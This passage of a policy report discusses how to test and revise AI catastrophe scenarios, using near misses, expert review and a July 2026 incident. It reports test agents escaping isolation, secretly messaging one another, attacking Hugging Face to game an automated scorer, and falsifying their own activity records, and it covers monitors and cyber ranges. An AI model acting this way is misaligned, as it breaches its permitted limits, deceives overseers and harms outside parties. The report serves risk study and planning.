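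The trial left out several steps. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. A planner should use them to adjust the estimate for one step and leave the other estimates unchanged. Dropping the whole scenario would be a mistake, especially since five people completed the three tasks without any AI.

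### Checking the story itself

No trial exists for most steps, so planners have to rely on easier checks. The simplest is to check whether the elements of a scenario fit together. Morphological analysis does this by crossing out impossible pairs. In *cross-impact balance*, experts score how strongly each element encourages or discourages the others. Suppose a scenario combines frequent attacks on water companies, tight budgets and security that stays weak for ten years. Experts might score the attacks as +2 towards stronger security and the budgets as +1 towards weaker security. The balance favours stronger security, so the writer has to explain why the companies never improved it.

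Both methods check a combination of elements but not the sequence of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that an event can be allowed when it happens and still cause a contradiction later. In the water scenario, the staff might disconnect the pump computers from the office network on the second day. If the criminals return through that network on the fifth, the story contradicts itself, even though each event makes sense alone. Planners who draft scenarios with language models should check for such contradictions especially carefully because Abdelwahed and colleagues cite research showing that these stories read smoothly but often fail to stay consistent.

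Consistency is a weak test of plausibility, however, because a scenario can be consistent and still extremely unlikely. Adding an explanation for every contradiction makes a scenario more consistent but less probable.

*Scenario scrutiny*, a method named by AI Futures Project, tests a proposed policy more than the scenario itself. People proposing a policy try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is following their own incentives. When the group did this for its own proposals, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. It therefore rewrote the earlier part of the scenario to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its current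 priorities to match.

The repair team for water companies shows how this could work for a preparedness target. The target was for one team to reach any large water company within twelve hours, and the team needs two days to restore supply. Criminals who have found a method that works have good reason to use it again. If they stop the pumps of four cities on the same day, the team will finish in the last city on about the eighth day. The original target assumed, without saying so, that there would be only one attack at a time. The government could add teams, or train each company's own staff to run the pumps by hand.

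AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing scenarios can give writers false confidence, because they may skip the parts they don't understand, and can fix their attention on one future. A scenario also doesn't show which of its details are certain or which ones its conclusion depends on. The group recommends outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting points. For a policy that would bring only a small improvement, it suggests asking how much the writer had to distort the most likely story for the policy to make a difference. That question is also useful for preparedness targets, because an official can invent a crisis to justify a project they already favour.

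The remaining check is a review by specialists whose job is to find fault. They are better placed than planners to notice a missing obstacle, but the experiment with doctors suggests they may be no better at judging how likely a whole sequence is. It is safer to ask them about individual steps and calculate the overall probability separately.

Planners can also test the reviewers. SaferAI did this by falsifying three of the 12 estimates it sent to a cybersecurity expert. The table shows the best guesses for the three steps of a ransomware attack.

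| Step | Original | Falsified | The expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

All three objections were in the right direction, but two were mild. The two false estimates that drew mild objections would alone more than double the attack's estimated chance of success (0.85 × 0.90 compared with 0.50 × 0.70), so a planner who ignored a comment like "a little high" could be badly wrong about the overall probability. The expert also knew that the scenario might contain false values and was probably more suspicious than usual. Murray and colleagues publish the comments on the three false estimates but none on the other nine, so readers can't tell whether the expert also objected to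 sound estimates.

Three catches out of three is also weak evidence of a high success rate. A reviewer who notices only 37% of false estimates would catch three in a row about one time in 20. To be as confident that reviewers notice at least 90%, planners would need 29 catches without a miss. They could collect these over several reviews by planting a few false estimates in each. Some of the planted estimates should be only slightly wrong, because even a non-expert could notice that 90% has been changed to 25%.

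## Checking the set against events and revising it

Planting false estimates tests whether reviewers are alert, but it doesn't show whether the scenarios resemble anything that will happen. The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with later events, as insurers can do with flood models. Jackson and colleagues explain that this fails for AI catastrophes because none has happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. Planners can still check the parts of a scenario set one at a time, using events that fall short of a catastrophe.

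### What near misses can show

In the water case, the estimate with AI is 0.06 successful attacks a year, so planners should expect to see none in a year or two, whether or not the estimate is right. The earlier steps of an attack happen more often, so planners have more events to compare with the estimate. The table compares the estimate for two years with some invented findings.

| | Expected in two years | Found by investigators |
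|---|---|---|
| Entries to an office network | 2 | 4 |
| Undetected moves to the pump computers | 0.6 | 3 |
| Cities without water | 0.12 | 0 |

Planners learn very little from the fact that no city lost its supply. That would happen 89% of the time if the estimate were right, and 55% of the time if the true rate were five times as high. The three undetected moves are much more informative, because three or more would occur only about 2% of the time if the estimate were right. The planners should therefore raise their figures for the number of attempts or the success of the first two steps, without waiting for a city to lose its supply.

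The data is hard to get. Jackson and colleagues describe AI near misses as poorly documented, and companies have legal reasons not to disclose them. Participants in their workshop suggested legal protection for good-faith reports and an independent body to collect them, as NASA does for aviation.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A planner can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tests the company ran, so it may be hard to use.

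### Do the rankings hold?

When there are no events to compare against, planners can at least check whether their results are consistent. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. One measure of importance is the *Shapley value*, which divides a total change among its causes by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added.

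Suppose two panels both expect AI to raise successful attacks on water companies from 0.01 to 0.12 a year. The first panel thinks attempts will double and the success rate of the undetected move will rise from 5% to 30%. The second thinks attempts will quadruple and the move will succeed 15% of the time. For the first panel, the extra attempts add 0.01 if they are counted before the higher success rate and 0.06 if they are counted after it, so their average contribution is 0.035.

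| | Due to more attempts | Due to the undetected move | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Second panel | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.11 |

Although the two panels' totals are similar, the first panel's numbers support testing movement through networks, while the second's give slightly more support to finding out how many more criminals AI attracts.

A stable order would be somewhat reassuring, but Jackson and colleagues caution that it shows a model is coherent, not that it is accurate. Two panels could both overlook that attackers can get in through a contractor's equipment and still agree on everything else.

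### Assumptions that an event can refute

Planners can revise a scenario more easily if they wrote down what they were taking for granted. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence and the level of confidence. It also helps to record what would prove each assumption wrong and what the planners would then have to redo. Some entries for the water case might be:

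| Assumption | What would refute it | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs the model throughout the attack | A model completes one attack alone | The list of actors, and any test that relies on human participants |
| Most water companies connect their office and pump computers | A survey finds that most have separated them | The middle step and its test |
| Only one city needs the repair team at a time | Two attacks in the same week | The number of teams |

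An assumption such as "AI will remain mainly a tool" would not help test the scenarios, because people could argue after almost any event that it still held.

### The July incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out how to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

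Several elements of this had appeared in published scenario sets and safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers loss of control. But a category that broad would match almost any serious misbehaviour by an AI system, so its inclusion is weak evidence of foresight.

The setting had also appeared earlier, but only for models that reach a certain capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards for "a model under development" that reaches its Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". Evaluation is part of development, so this rule could in principle have covered the July tests. However, OpenAI did not place any model at the Critical level until 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it for cybersecurity.

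METR assessed agents used inside four AI developers in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not ones that could withstand an active effort to shut them down.

RAND's 2025 exercise, Robot Insurgency, is probably the nearest match for many agents acting at once, although its agents attacked power and water across a whole country. SaferAI's team had left out AI agents as attackers because it expected them to matter little over the next 12 months. The incident came about seven months after the team published that reasoning. One attack doesn't show that the team was wrong about the share of risk from AI agents, but it is a good reason to reopen the decision. Mengesha and colleagues published their scenario library after the incident, so it can't count as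 a prediction.

None of these descriptions combines a large group of cooperating agents, an attack that starts from a test, and a desire to pass that test as the motive. California nevertheless calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the lawsuit it filed in November, arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, as L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it hardly suggests that the danger was a surprise. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

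The near misses partly support California's argument. Wijk and colleagues cite a presentation in which OpenAI described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training from May. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If the company knew about both at the time, it could easily have combined them in one scenario. If it found out only later, better monitoring would have helped more than better scenarios.

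Scenario sets need a stricter test than whether they match events, because a long enough list of dangers will match something. That test is whether the set led anyone to take precautions that would have worked. OpenAI's list included loss of control in May, but the company's precautions did not stop the attack in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. As a result of the incident, OpenAI now tests whether teams of its strongest models can reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

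### Replaying the incident

*Backtesting* means running a model or a safeguard on past data to see how well it would have done. Backtesting a whole risk model is difficult because sources vary widely in the damage they report, as Jackson and colleagues note. Testing a single safeguard is easier. OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity from July, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

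This result is encouraging but overstates the system's performance, since OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened. Agents in a recording also can't react to a new monitor, but live agents might, given that Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents in their data had successfully falsified parts of their own activity records.

A separate incident in September is better evidence, because the monitoring was already in place. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

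Results like these can change a preparedness target. In the earlier example of an escaped model, a report after half an hour rather than 24 hours would give the government almost 48 hours, instead of 24, to get 16 computing sites cut off. The government could count on that extra time only with developers whose monitoring was equally good.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one called The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had beaten it in every completed run.

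The table's counts for the first network come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and those for the second come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Newer version of the same model | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
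| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because the prediction was specific, everyone could see that it was wrong.

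The five months also matter because a tester who starts building a replacement only after models beat the old test every time may have no useful test for months. Until the replacement is ready, testers can still use cost to distinguish between models that success rates no longer separate, as with the two Astra models.

The result weakens the water scenario's assumption that criminals must steer the model, because AISI gave the models an objective and no further help. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview also passed a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is relevant to the scenario's last step, disabling the pumps.

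Much remains unknown, though. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limits:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- Some standard Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
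- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Planners can handle this by splitting the middle step in two. Suppose criminals with an unrestricted model now get through 90% of networks that nobody is watching, and somewhere between 10% and 60% of those with security staff on duty. If half the water companies have such staff, the average success rate is between 50% and 75%, and expected damage rises from $300 million a year to between $500 million and $750 million. The entire range comes from uncertainty about the defenders, so the next test should include defenders. AISI's next version will instead separate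 attackers who start outside the network from those who start inside, which should help with the entry step.

### When to revise and what to retire

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit their scenarios at *signposts*, which are observable conditions agreed on in advance. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that updates should respond to new evidence rather than only follow a schedule. Such evidence includes a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption.

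A yearly review can miss rapid progress on the test networks. A government that reviewed its cyber scenarios every January would have found in January 2026 that no model could beat even AISI's small network. By its next review, two models would have beaten the hardest one. A better signpost would be the first model to succeed in three runs out of ten on any current network. The government would then rewrite the affected step within a month, and the testers would start building a harder network.

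Signposts aren't enough by themselves, because a slow change may never trigger one and people with something to lose can argue about whether an event counts. A fixed review date deals with both problems if planners must then confirm or change every scenario in writing.

Revising only after a shock has a different weakness. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after the attack and after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. Rules written that quickly after an incident may focus too much on preventing the same incident again.

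Planners also need a way to retire scenarios. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the US National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s were still shaping a list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. One remedy is to record beside each target the scenarios it depends on. When planners retire a scenario, any target that depended on it alone lapses unless someone makes a new case for it. In the US example, retiring the anthrax scenario would have ended the target of 47 dispensing sites.

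A scenario can be retired when one of its necessary assumptions is no longer true, or when removing it would not change any test or target. A long period without incidents is not a good reason to retire it, because rare events are often far apart. A model passing the scenario's test is not a good reason either, and usually makes the scenario more urgent. A developer may still want to drop a test its model has just passed, because the result could oblige it to add safeguards. The rules should therefore require a replacement that is at least as demanding before anyone can drop the old test.

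### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can check these decisions only if they can see them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

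| | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk identification is the part closest to choosing scenarios because it includes risk modelling. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is the kind of search most likely to find an unfamiliar combination like July's. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time. Unless companies log each change and the reason for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment for good reason or backed away from it.

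The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do or how well they do it. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, took their criteria from an earlier proposal that some of them co-wrote, so a company with a good but different method might score poorly. Several frameworks have changed since they were scored.

Direct access can reveal much more. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which they studied over six days at the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text. The agreed scope left out how well the safeguards worked and whether the behaviour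 was part of a wider pattern. A planner can therefore learn from the report how the attack developed, but not how often to expect similar attacks.

A sufficiently detailed scenario is also a plan for an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish everything. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving the detailed steps and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. They also thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact values.

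Mengesha and colleagues argue that publishing their work does more good than harm, since the scenarios come from public sources and the list describes what governments do, not how to attack them. This argument is convincing for a list of what any government would need, but less so for an audit showing that a particular country can't get 16 computing sites cut off on a Sunday night. A government could publish its scenarios and targets but show its exercise results only to auditors and legislators.

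A useful record of a rejected scenario could be a single line giving the actor, the type of target and the reason for rejection. An entry such as "AI agents acting alone, left out because we expect them to cause little of the next year's harm" would not help an attacker, but after July any reader could have asked whether the reason still held.
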